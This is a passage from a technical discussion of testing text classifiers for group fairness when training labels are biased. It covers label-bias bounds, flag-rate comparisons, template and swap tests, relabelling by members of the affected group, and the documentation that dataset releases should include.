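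Enforcing fairness on biased labels can harm a group whose own labels are correct. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in a census dataset and trained a classifier to have the same TPR for women and men. Adding this requirement lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels they had not changed.

### Why a fairer classifier can look less accurate

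Developers often find that making a classifier fairer lowers its accuracy. Biased labels can lower the measured accuracy even when the fairer classifier makes fewer real mistakes. In a variation on the earlier example of group A with shared errors, developers retrain the classifier until it flags only 80 of A's 800 harmless texts, the same share as for group B. Annotators had mislabelled 30 of those 80 texts as toxic. The classifier still flags 160 of the 200 toxic texts.

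| Group A | Original classifier | Fairer classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 240 | 80 | 0 |
| Accuracy on true labels | 72% | 88% | 100% |
| Accuracy on biased labels | 86% | 78% | 84% |
| TPR on biased labels | 86.1% | 52.8% | 55.6% |

The fairer classifier labels 160 more texts correctly, but its measured accuracy is 8 points lower. Even a perfect classifier would score lower than the original one. A team that chose the model with the highest measured accuracy would keep the one that wrongly flags 30% of A's harmless texts.

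*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) gives an example with real tweets. In their system, an encoder turns each tweet into numbers, which a classifier uses to predict whether the tweet is abusive and an "adversary" uses to guess whether it is in AAE. They trained the encoder to help the classifier while reducing the adversary to random guessing, which should remove information about dialect. They trained one version on Founta and colleagues' tweets and another on Davidson and colleagues'. They also ran both versions on 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, and assumed that all of these tweets were harmless.

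| Training data and measure | Standard classifier | Debiased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Founta: accuracy | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| Founta: FPR for abuse on AAE test tweets | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta: FPR on the 20,000 tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson: accuracy | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Davidson: FPR for "offensive" on AAE test tweets | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson: FPR on the 20,000 tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

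On Founta and colleagues' data, the debiased classifier raised fewer false alarms and lost 0.9 points of accuracy, though its macro-averaged F1 rose slightly, from 66.2 to 66.8. Some of the accuracy loss may be real, and some may come from harmless AAE tweets that annotators had labelled abusive and the debiased classifier correctly did not flag. The accuracy figures can't separate the two.

Xia and colleagues describe FPRs measured on these datasets as lower bounds, since annotators probably overestimated the toxicity of AAE. A measured FPR is a lower bound only if the classifier flags harmless tweets mislabelled as toxic more often than tweets labelled harmless, as the weighted average above shows. A classifier trained on the same annotators' labels probably does.

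The method failed on Davidson and colleagues' data. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set as toxic, which left only 49 for measuring the debiased classifier's FPR on AAE. Xia and colleagues suspect that this is too few for a representative result. But the FPR on the 20,000 other tweets didn't fall either, which a small test set can't explain. The training data probably contained too few AAE tweets labelled harmless for the classifier to learn to recognise them.

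A dataset with two sets of labels allows a more direct check. *ABCFair* (2024), a comparison of fairness methods, trained classifiers on the biased labels of a dataset about school performance and tested them on both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels, as usual, but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to best balance fairness and accuracy on biased labels did worse on unbiased ones, so developers who tested only on biased labels would have picked the wrong method. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes a 2019 study by Wick and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion with simulated fair labels.

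Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that there are always "ideal" distributions of data on which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate, even if the same classifier shows a trade-off on the data at hand. They conclude that developers should measure accuracy against ideal data. But the existence of an ideal distribution doesn't show that the real world resembles it. Enforcing demographic parity can also reduce accuracy even when the labels are flawless, as Hardt and colleagues' objection to it implies. A drop in accuracy after debiasing therefore proves neither that the developers went too far nor that the labels were biased.

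Biased data can also make a fairness correction look more effective than it is. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents software that adds a known bias to clean data, applies a fairness method and tests the result on both the biased and the clean data. In one demonstration, Akpinar and colleagues removed examples of one group from the training data and applied a standard correction. On the biased data, the correction seemed to help more as the bias grew, but on the clean data it made little difference. This comparison requires data whose true labels are known, so they recommend using the software mainly with synthetic data.

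### Where an estimate of label bias could come from

The bound on the true FPR is useful only if a tester has some idea of β. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper about testing fairness in production systems, observes that researchers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. The most direct way to measure it is to have better-informed people relabel a random sample from each group.

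Under shared errors, group A has 360 texts labelled toxic. Suppose speakers of A's dialect re-read 100 of these, chosen at random, and judge 44 harmless. The estimate of β is then 0.36 × 0.44, or about 0.16, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.035. If the tester finds that the classifier flagged 41 of those 44, the estimate of β1 is about 0.15 and the estimated FPR is 29.8%, close to the true 30%. Carefully relabelling 100 texts can therefore narrow a wide range to a usable estimate. This only works if the second set of judges is right more often than the first. To find toxic texts that were labelled harmless, the tester would also have to relabel some texts with that label.

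A single published error rate for a whole dataset is of little use in a fairness test, because readers can't tell from it whether the errors are more common in one group's texts or whether classifiers repeat them. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite a review that found label errors in 30% of a random sample of 1,000 comments from GoEmotions, but that figure alone isn't enough to work out how the errors affect the measured gap between groups.

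Statisticians have also tried to estimate label errors from the labels themselves. One method assumes that some people are certain to belong to the positive class. For example, if the defendants with the highest predicted risk were rearrested only 85% of the time, we would estimate that the police miss 15% of reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS data and estimated that the records missed between 12% and 18% of White reoffenders, depending on the prediction model. A closely related method, which assumes that everyone's outcome is fully predictable, gave about 55%. Fogliato and colleagues consider these assumptions unlikely to hold in practice. Both methods also assume that all reoffenders in a group are equally likely to escape arrest, much as Liao and Naghizadeh assume that errors are spread evenly over texts.

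Another approach is to train a model on the data and look for labels that differ from its confident predictions. Parikh and colleagues tried this with their altered outlines. When they had shrunk half of the women's outlines, the method correctly showed that suspected errors were concentrated among women and that the outlines tended to be too small. When they had shrunk all of the women's outlines, the signal weakened because the model had learned to predict the smaller outlines. The method works worst when label bias is most consistent, which is also when correcting a fairness test matters most.

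Automatic label correction has the same limitation. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) compared six correction methods in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* by adding bias to data they assumed to be clean. They also tested classifiers on labels corrected by one of these methods, as a developer without clean data would have to. They caution that results measured on corrected labels need careful interpretation because nobody can determine the unbiased labels.

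### When nobody can estimate it

A tester without a credible estimate of β can instead calculate how much label bias it would take to change the conclusion. For example, two groups might both have a measured FPR of 10%, with 200 texts labelled toxic and 800 labelled harmless in each. For one group's true FPR to be 15%, annotators would have to have mislabelled as toxic at least 47 harmless texts that the classifier also flagged. That is almost a quarter of the group's toxic labels. People who know the data can debate whether so many errors are plausible, which is easier than guessing β without evidence.

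A small amount of label bias can overturn the result. Suppose that annotators labelled 97% of a group's texts toxic, as with AAE in Davidson and colleagues' data, and that the classifier flags 40% of the remaining 3%. If annotators wrongly labelled one in ten of the group's texts toxic, and the classifier flagged all of those, the true FPR would be (0.012 + 0.10) / 0.13, or 86%. We could then learn almost nothing from the measured rate of 40% about how the classifier treats the group's harmless texts, and collecting more texts with the same kind of labels would not help.

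## Tests that do not rest on the disputed labels

Researchers have tried several ways to test classifiers without relying on the disputed labels. They have compared how often classifiers flag each group's texts, written test sentences whose labels nobody should dispute, asked members of the affected group for new labels, and asked people directly whether a classifier's output is biased. Each approach replaces trust in the original labels with another assumption that can also be wrong.

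### Comparing flagging rates

The simplest test needs only a classifier and texts from two groups. The tester measures how often the classifier flags each group's texts and assumes that both groups write hateful texts equally often. Any difference in flag rates then counts as bias, which makes this a test of demographic parity.

Thomas Davidson, Debasmita Bhattacharya and Ingmar Weber ran such a test in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then took the tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had used to build their dialect model, and kept users whose language the model rated, on average, at least 80% "black-aligned" or 80% "white-aligned". The first group had 1.1 million tweets and the second had 14.5 million. Using bootstrapping, they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets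 from each group and averaged the share of tweets that each classifier assigned to each class.

| Training data and class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 |
| Davidson and colleagues: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 |
| Founta and colleagues: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 |
| Founta and colleagues: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 |
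| Golbeck and colleagues: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 |

Only one class was assigned more often to white-aligned tweets than to black-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data labelled 0.3% of white-aligned tweets racist, compared with 0.1% of black-aligned tweets. The ratios between the groups' rates are more informative than the study's significance tests, which treat the 1,000 samples as independent evidence even though they were drawn from the same tweets. Drawing more samples would have made any difference look more significant.

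The researchers acknowledge that the groups' true rates may differ. We can check how large that difference would have to be. If a classifier has the same TPR and FPR for both groups, the gap in flagging rates is

(difference in true rates) × (TPR − FPR).

The classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data caught 53% of the hateful tweets in its held-out data. At that rate, a real difference could explain the whole 3-point gap in hate speech only if black-aligned tweets were hateful at least 5.7 percentage points more often (3.0 / 0.53). Even if the classifier caught every hateful tweet, the difference would have to be 3 points. Either difference is hard to believe, because Founta and colleagues estimate that no type of abuse makes up more than about 3% of tweets. The researchers had also expected more racism from white-aligned accounts, because African Americans are so often its targets.

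The argument is weaker for the "offensive" class, because one group may well swear more than another and the labels do not resolve whether swearing among friends is offensive.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber repeated the comparison among tweets that shared a keyword, to allow for differences in vocabulary. One keyword was a reclaimed form of the n-word, which was 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data labelled 57.8% of black-aligned and 64.5% of white-aligned tweets hate speech, reversing the gap in the original comparison. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data labelled 7.4% of black-aligned and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets hateful, a larger ratio than in the original comparison.

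In both comparisons, the classifier put more than 99% of each group's tweets into one of its two negative classes, so the gaps reflect only which negative label a tweet received. Like a test set collected by keyword, the keyword comparison also leaves out the harm to a group that comes from using a word more often. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets, and the classifier called 57.8% of those hate speech, which adds 1.3 points to the group's overall rate. For white-aligned tweets, the word adds 0.1 points. This one word accounts for about 1.2 points of the 3-point gap between the groups, and the keyword comparison leaves out all 1.2.

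It is harder to defend the assumption that two groups have equal true rates of toxic comments when the groups are the people being discussed rather than the people writing. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 56 language models on 1,000 real comments that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention White people, and treats equal rates of "toxic" answers as fair. If people attack one group more often in those comments, a model that judged every comment correctly would fail the test.

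### Sentences written for the test

Testers who write their own sentences can control how the examples for each group differ. They usually change only a name or identity word and assume that both versions should get the same score.

For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 sentences made from 11 templates, such as "[person] made me feel [emotion word]" and "I saw [person] in the market". They filled the [person] slot with either a phrase such as "my son" or "my daughter", or one of 40 first names, half associated with African Americans and half with European Americans. They then tested 219 systems entered in a competition to rate, from 0 to 1, the intensity of emotions in tweets. They didn't need correct scores because they only compared each system's scores for sentences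 that differed only in the person mentioned.

Of 46 entries that rated anger, 28 gave significantly higher scores to sentences with African American names and 7 gave lower ones. For joy, 30 of 45 entries gave these sentences lower scores. About three quarters of the entries for each emotion gave significantly different scores to sentences about men and women. The average differences were small, at most 0.03, but changing one gendered word moved one entry's score by 0.34. How much a consistent difference of 0.03 matters depends on how a company uses the scores.

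Most entries that showed no significant difference were also poor at rating real tweets. A classifier can pass this kind of test if its scores depend little on the text. The same is true of the test in *When to Invoke* (2026), which measures how much a model's toxicity scores vary when only the group named in a sentence changes.

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by giving each sentence a correct label. The team wrote 3,728 short texts for 29 tests, 18 covering ways of expressing hate and 11 covering harmless texts that resemble it. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. The table shows how often two classifiers, Perspective as of December 2020 and a language model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, were right on some of the tests.

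| Example | Correct label | Perspective | Trained on Davidson and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | hateful | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| "I love [group]." | harmless | 54.0% | 21.7% |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | harmless | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | harmless | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Someone uses a reclaimed slur | harmless | 28.4% | 39.5% |

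Both classifiers usually flagged people who quoted hate to condemn it, which suggests they would also have flagged the woman who spelled out the slur she heard on the bus.

HateCheck can also compare target groups, because 421 of its sentences are repeated for each of seven groups. The classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data correctly classified 35% of the sentences that mentioned women and 69% to 74% of those that mentioned any other group. Perspective correctly classified about 80% for every group. A third classifier, SiftNinja, also had fairly even rates, but they were only 23% to 28% because it flagged almost nothing, so it gave no group much protection. Overall accuracy can also hide opposite errors, such as missed attacks on one group and false alarms about another, so a tester should look at hateful and harmless sentences separately.

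A more basic limit of template tests is that they mostly test how a classifier treats mentions of a group, and provide little evidence about how it treats writing by members of that group. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that they did not examine texts written by different groups and leave this to future work. HateCheck comes a little closer to testing such writing because it includes 81 examples of reclaimed slurs, but it contains no natural conversation.

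The sentences' labels are also human judgments. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that each sentence in the Equity Evaluation Corpus gets its emotion label from its template, which the researchers wrote. That is reasonable for "My daughter feels devastated", but many short sentences have no clear label. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "They are terrible", which is toxic if "they" are immigrants and harmless if "they" are computers. If "they" are singers, the label depends on the definition of toxicity.

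Röttger and colleagues checked their labels with ten trained annotators, who agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93). But the team had already left out kinds of text that people disagree about, such as hateful jokes. After the check, it removed another 173 sentences that annotators had disputed or that came from the same templates. This makes the remaining labels hard to dispute, but it excludes the cases where label bias matters most. The label for a reclaimed slur also depends on the unstated assumption that the speaker belongs to the group the slur targets.

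Some researchers swap identity words in real posts to get more natural sentences. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services using 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts and 25,738 pairs based on templates. The paper states two assumptions: that both versions have the same or a neutral meaning, and that neither identity word interacts with the rest of the sentence in a special way. Real posts often break these assumptions. For example, replacing "Black" with "White" in "Black people couldn't vote here until 1965" turns a true statement about history into a false one, and a classifier might reasonably score the two differently.

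Swapping also misses bias that comes from words it does not swap. Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless comments about Muslims, yet the swap test found no large bias against words for Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the service was reacting to related words, such as "Islam", which the swaps left unchanged.

### Relabelling by members of the group

Collecting new labels lets a tester use natural posts that templates can't cover. The tester takes a sample of texts, asks people from the affected group to label them and recalculates the error rates. This assumes that these people judge the texts more accurately than the original annotators did. Dorn and colleagues made this assumption when they used labels from speakers of African American English to test for false predictions of anger.

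The tester first has to decide who belongs to the group. *ModelCitizens* counts annotators as in-group if they identify with the group that a post targets. It has labels from 828 Americans for 6,822 machine-written posts and conversations, with three in-group and three out-group ratings for each. Its definition of in-group suits a test of whether a classifier protects Muslims from abuse, but a test of whether the classifier misreads AAE needs people who know the dialect, whatever their race. The definition also leaves it unclear whether a Muslim man is in-group for an attack on Muslim women.

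In-group annotators also disagree with each other. Agreement between annotators in *ModelCitizens* ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, on a scale similar to kappa's. This makes its main result, that in-group and out-group labels differed for 27.5% of posts, harder to interpret, because any two panels of three people will often differ. If every annotator had a 25% chance of calling a post toxic, two random panels would reach different majority verdicts 26% of the time.

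The direction of the differences is better evidence. For posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, it was more common for the out-group to label a post toxic and the in-group to consider it harmless than the reverse. Two panels with the same views would be equally likely to differ in either direction. Comparing the in-group panel with a second in-group panel would show how much of the 27.5% is due to chance.

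*ModelCitizens* also scored existing moderation tools against the in-group labels and found an average accuracy of 63.6%. Part of the shortfall from 100% must come from the labels, since another three in-group annotators would not have reproduced them exactly.

Annotators with relevant expertise don't guarantee fairer labels either. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the Waseem dataset in the first table, yet the classifier trained on it classified black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber suggest that activists may share other annotators' biases. The activists may also not have known AAE. The disparity could also come from the choice of tweets, which Waseem and Hovy collected by keyword search.

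The labels can be fairly cheap. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, spent about $4,000 to have 1,000 people judge 20 pairs of comments each, or 20 cents per pair. At that price, five labels each for 500 texts from eight groups would also cost $4,000. Finding the annotators is harder. *ModelCitizens* covers eight of the 13 groups in its source data, partly because those eight were well represented on the recruitment site. Recruiting from a small group whose members rarely do such work will require outreach and higher pay.

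A more serious problem is that separate panels may apply different standards. Suppose one group's annotators tolerate crude jokes and the other group's annotators call them hateful. A classifier that flags the same share of both groups' jokes will have more false positives for the first group, although it treats the two alike. To detect this, the tester can have both panels label some of the same posts. If one panel is more lenient about everyone's posts, it is applying a looser standard. If it is more lenient only about its own group's posts, it may understand them better or be favouring them.

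In-group annotators know better than outsiders what a post means, but what a platform should allow is a separate question. A tester can separate the two by asking AAE speakers what a post means and then applying one written rule to everyone's posts. For example, an AAE speaker could explain that "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday", which no sensible rule would ban. This method works less well when people disagree about the rule itself, such as whether outsiders may use a reclaimed slur.

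### Asking people whether an output is biased

A tester can also show people a text and the classifier's decision, and ask whether the decision looks biased. This assumes that people can recognise bias. In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022) collected such judgments to check a new fairness measure. The measure estimates how strongly a classifier's output responds to small changes in the parts of a text that carry information about gender.

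One study used two classifiers, one that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and one that labelled comments as toxic or not. For each classifier, at least three crowd workers judged whether each of 900 decisions was biased. Their instructions included an example of bias in which the classifier guesses that Mary, who has 25 years of experience in data analytics, is a nurse. The workers judged roughly half of the decisions biased, but their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.43 for occupations and 0.47 for toxicity. With such an even split, these kappas mean that two workers would agree on a little over 70% of decisions, compared with 50% by guessing.

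Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a single decision is weak evidence of bias. The classifier might have guessed "nurse" for a man with Mary's biography too, and the workers had no way to know. The best version of the new measure correlated with their judgments at 0.44 for occupations and 0.37 for toxicity. The usual test, swapping gendered words, did worse, at 0.33 and 0.21. This could mean that swapping misses subtle bias, or that the workers saw bias in errors that had nothing to do with gender.

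The study also depends on the reference labels, because Krishna and colleagues showed workers only decisions that were wrong according to those labels. This gave the researchers more examples of bias to study, but it left out every mistake that the classifier shared with the annotators, because those counted as correct decisions.

Lerner and colleagues showed people two similar comments about different groups and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. This is an easier question for people who don't know how a classifier works. People can agree that two comments deserve the same treatment even if they disagree about whether either is toxic. Each person also guessed how the average American would answer.

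The answers still varied between groups. When giving their own opinions, people whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds of accepting different treatment than people with a bachelor's degree, and political independents had 19% lower odds than Democrats. Age also made a significant difference, although the paper's table and text conflict on its direction. White and non-White people differed significantly only in their guesses about the average American, and the same was true of LGBTQ+ people and others.

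Lerner and colleagues chose 1,500 pairs because they had divided earlier annotators, so people probably agree more about ordinary comments. Even so, a tester who asks people about fairness has to decide whose answers count, just as one who asks about toxicity does. Direct questions are most useful for finding decisions that deserve a closer look, but they can't establish how large a gap is.

### Reporting the gap under several sets of labels

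Since no set of labels is beyond dispute, a tester can calculate the gap between groups with several sets and report all the results. The tester draws random posts from each group and runs the classifier on them once. Different panels then label the same posts. Because the classifier's decisions stay fixed, any change in the measured gap comes from the labels.

A hypothetical example uses 1,000 posts from each of two groups of authors, A and B. The public misreads some harmless posts in group A's dialect as hateful, and people disagree about whether some borderline posts from both groups are hateful.

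| Kind of post | Group A: posts | Group A: flagged | Group B: posts | Group B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly hateful | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Harmless, but outsiders misread the dialect | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Plainly harmless | 800 | 16 | 900 | 18 |

In practice, the tester would see only the labels and wouldn't know which row each post belongs in. Group A's panel reads the group's dialect correctly and considers the borderline posts harmless, while Group B's panel considers them hateful.

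| Source of the labels | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, borderline posts count as harmless | 4.2% | 4.0% | 0.2 points |
| Each group's own panel, own standards | 11.2% | 2.0% | 9.2 points |
| Each group's own panel, written rule allows borderline posts | 11.2% | 4.0% | 7.2 points |
| Each group's own panel, written rule bans borderline posts | 9.6% | 2.0% | 7.6 points |

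The gap almost disappears with the public's labels. With labels from people who know the dialect, it is at least 7 points under either written rule, so the finding doesn't depend on how strict the rule is. Letting each panel use its own standards adds about 2 points to the gap that are unrelated to the classifier. The flagging rates, 14.6% for group A and 7.8% for group B, also point to a difference.

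The tester should decide in advance which row to use to answer the main question, because otherwise a company could choose the most flattering one. For a platform that enforces a written policy, that row would be one of the last two. If nobody who knows the dialect is available, the tester can instead report the range of true FPRs from a sensitivity analysis.

No audit of a moderation system from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the gap between groups in this way. *ModelCitizens* has the necessary in-group and out-group labels for the same posts, but it treats only the in-group labels as correct when it tests moderation tools. Hartmann and colleagues come close with a different method. They compared the five services' error rates for eight target groups on four existing datasets, and added the swap test because errors in the datasets' labels could look like errors by the services.

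In their audit, Perspective's false positive rate was 1.2% on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements, and 42.3% on HateXplain. But these datasets contain different texts as well as different labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

Two of the researchers also re-read a random 5% of the services' errors on these two datasets. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. They judged 7% to 12% of the supposed false negatives harmless. They give these shares for each service but not for each target group, so readers can't use them to correct the gaps between groups. They re-read only cases where a service and the label disagreed, so they couldn't find mistakes that the services share with the annotators.

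## What a dataset release should record about its texts, annotators and labels

Most testers use a dataset that someone else built, and its creators have often released only the texts and one label for each. A tester who knows which group each text belongs to can use these to calculate a false positive rate (FPR) for every group, but can't tell how many of the false positives come from annotators' mistakes or what kinds of text the creators left out.

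### Three documentation formats

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement. The statement explains why the creators chose the texts and which variety of the language the texts use. It gives the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the people who wrote and labelled the texts, as well as the time, place, intended audience, genre and topic of the texts. The full version belongs in the paper that presents the dataset, and later papers that use the data should include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

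For example, Bender and Friedman wrote a statement for Waseem and Hovy's tweets and the labels that Waseem later collected from activists. A classifier trained on the activists' labels was harsher on black-aligned tweets, and one possible explanation is that the activists didn't know African American English (AAE). According to the statement, only one of the 16 activists was a native speaker of English, as well as Danish, and most of the others were native speakers of Danish. This makes the explanation more plausible, but it doesn't prove that they misread the dialect.

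The format covers how many people wrote the texts, but not how many texts each person wrote. The same statement mentions more than 1,500 Twitter accounts, yet Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its format from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that describes how it behaves. Its questions suit any kind of data and run from the dataset's purpose to its maintenance. For fairness testing, the most useful ones cover how the creators sampled the texts, how they identified subpopulations, whether they kept the raw data and which uses people should avoid. Creators should read all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. When Gebru and colleagues tested a draft with product teams at two technology companies,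 the teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections.

*CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), asks for more detail about the annotators' work, including their exact instructions, their pay, the viewpoints the team sought or screened out, and how individual answers became the released labels. In a hypothetical example, annotators rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity and their overall agreement is low (a kappa of 0.25), but many demographic groups agree well among themselves and differ from the majority. If the dataset's documentation reported only overall agreement, these labels would look merely noisy.

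*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) adds questions about the errors that can enter at each step of collecting data from online platforms. It includes a completed example for a dataset on sexism.

### How much creators report

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in major language technology conferences and journals. They used a language model to extract what each paper reported about its annotation, which gave them 2,667 separate annotation tasks.

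| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Released annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and sentiment were not much better, although annotators' backgrounds matter most there. In a separate set of 72 tasks that people coded by hand, no paper reported the annotators' political orientation.

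The percentages are approximate, because the model agreed with the hand-coded answers only moderately well, about as well as two people agreed with each other. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation, so reporting in the field as a whole may be worse.

Hate speech datasets also lack information that a fairness test needs. In *HatePRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) checked 38 papers presenting such datasets in 20 languages. A third of the papers didn't clearly define hate speech, which makes it hard to tell a labelling mistake from a label that follows a different standard. Only one of the 38 recommended how to use the data.

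Users who rely on a dataset's download page may see even less than the paper reports. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) inspected these pages for 100 popular datasets of all kinds in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023. Three pages mentioned possible bias or upsetting content, and two named uses to avoid. The site's design made a difference. On Hugging Face, which gives creators a template, 11 of 25 pages had some information about the people who processed or labelled the data, compared with none of the 75 pages on the other three sites.

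Research on students' written feedback about teaching has similar gaps. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies and found that 97.4% described their dataset, 57.2% described how people labelled it and 12.8% reported how well annotators agreed.

### What GoEmotions' bias statement lets a user check

GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, is better documented than most. Demszky and colleagues list four possible sources of bias in its release notes. Knowing about each one helps a user judge what a fairness test on the data can detect, but leaves a further question open.

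| Possible source of bias | What a user can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and its users | Error rates may be different on a site with other users | Which groups wrote the comments, and so the FPR for each author group |
| Lists of offensive words used as a filter | The data can't show whether a classifier sees anger in friendly uses of the removed words | How many comments each group lost |
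| The team's judgments about offensive mentions of identity | Comments about some groups may be unusually mild | How many comments about each group the team removed, and whether members of the group would agree |
| Annotators who were all native English speakers from India | Annotators may have misread slang from other countries | Whether they did, how often and for which groups |

Suppose a developer finds that a classifier wrongly classifies as angry 12% of the comments that appear to be in AAE and 6% of the others. The statement gives the developer reason to doubt this gap, but no way to tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller. Individual ratings would show whether annotators disagreed more about the AAE comments, but finding a misreading that all the annotators shared would take new labels from AAE speakers. Neither kind of label can correct for the filter, because nobody rated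 the comments it removed.

Documentation can also become less accurate when another site repeats it. On its GoEmotions page, Hugging Face repeats the bias statement but leaves the section on the annotation process blank. It also says that three crowdworkers produced the annotations. Most comments had three annotators each, drawn from a pool of 82. A tester who relied on the page might conclude that the habits of the same three people had shaped every label.

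### The case for releasing individual ratings

The individual ratings for GoEmotions are public, and TensorFlow's *go emotions* page lists 211,225 of them. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) used them in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* to measure how well each annotator agreed with the majority. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, so a classifier that reproduced the majority label perfectly would agree poorly with about a third of the annotators.

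These 27 people may have read the comments differently, but some may just have been careless, and a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot when an emotion is rare. Testers can't identify these annotators from the majority labels alone, but with the individual ratings they can investigate, for example by checking whether the 27 tend to agree with each other.

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in dataset releases, and each level makes further checks possible.

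| What the creators release | Example | What a tester can add |
|---|---|---|
| One label per text | Founta and colleagues' tweets | Error rates against that label |
| The votes for each label | Davidson and colleagues' tweets | Whether one group's texts divide annotators more |
| Each annotator's ratings, without names | GoEmotions | Whether a few annotators cause a gap, and how the gap changes under another aggregation rule |
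| Ratings and annotators' backgrounds | A sentiment dataset that Mark Díaz and others released in 2018 | Whether the gap depends on which group supplies the labels |

One analysis of the sentiment dataset tested whether majority labels represent some groups better than others. White annotators agreed with the majority slightly more than Black annotators did, with an average kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.37. The difference is small relative to the variation within each group, where individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.26. The reported significance test also implies about 2,390 data points, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once. The result is weak evidence of a racial difference, but the method is useful. Nobody can apply it to GoEmotions, because that release doesn't include the annotators' demographics.

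Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing annotators' backgrounds only when dataset creators can do so responsibly, because a rare combination of traits can identify someone. Díaz and colleagues give a hypothetical example of merging demographic categories until no annotator has a unique combination of traits.

### A record for fairness testing

A record should let a tester recalculate the gap between groups under different assumptions. The example below combines items from the three formats and adds one that none of them requires, an audit sample relabelled by people who know a group's language. Its entries describe an invented hate speech test set.

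| Field | Why a tester needs it | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, search terms and filters | To separate random texts from texts chosen for their words | A US city's online forum. 4,000 random posts, plus 1,000 found with 38 listed terms, each marked as random or searched. No word filter |
| Dates and dialects | To judge whether the slang is current and relevant | January to June 2026. American English, including AAE |
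| Authors | To check whether a few people dominate | 1,310 members, none with more than 12 posts |
| How the team identified groups | To know what "group" means in the results | Members said whether they speak AAE. Speakers wrote 800 of the random posts and others wrote 3,200 |
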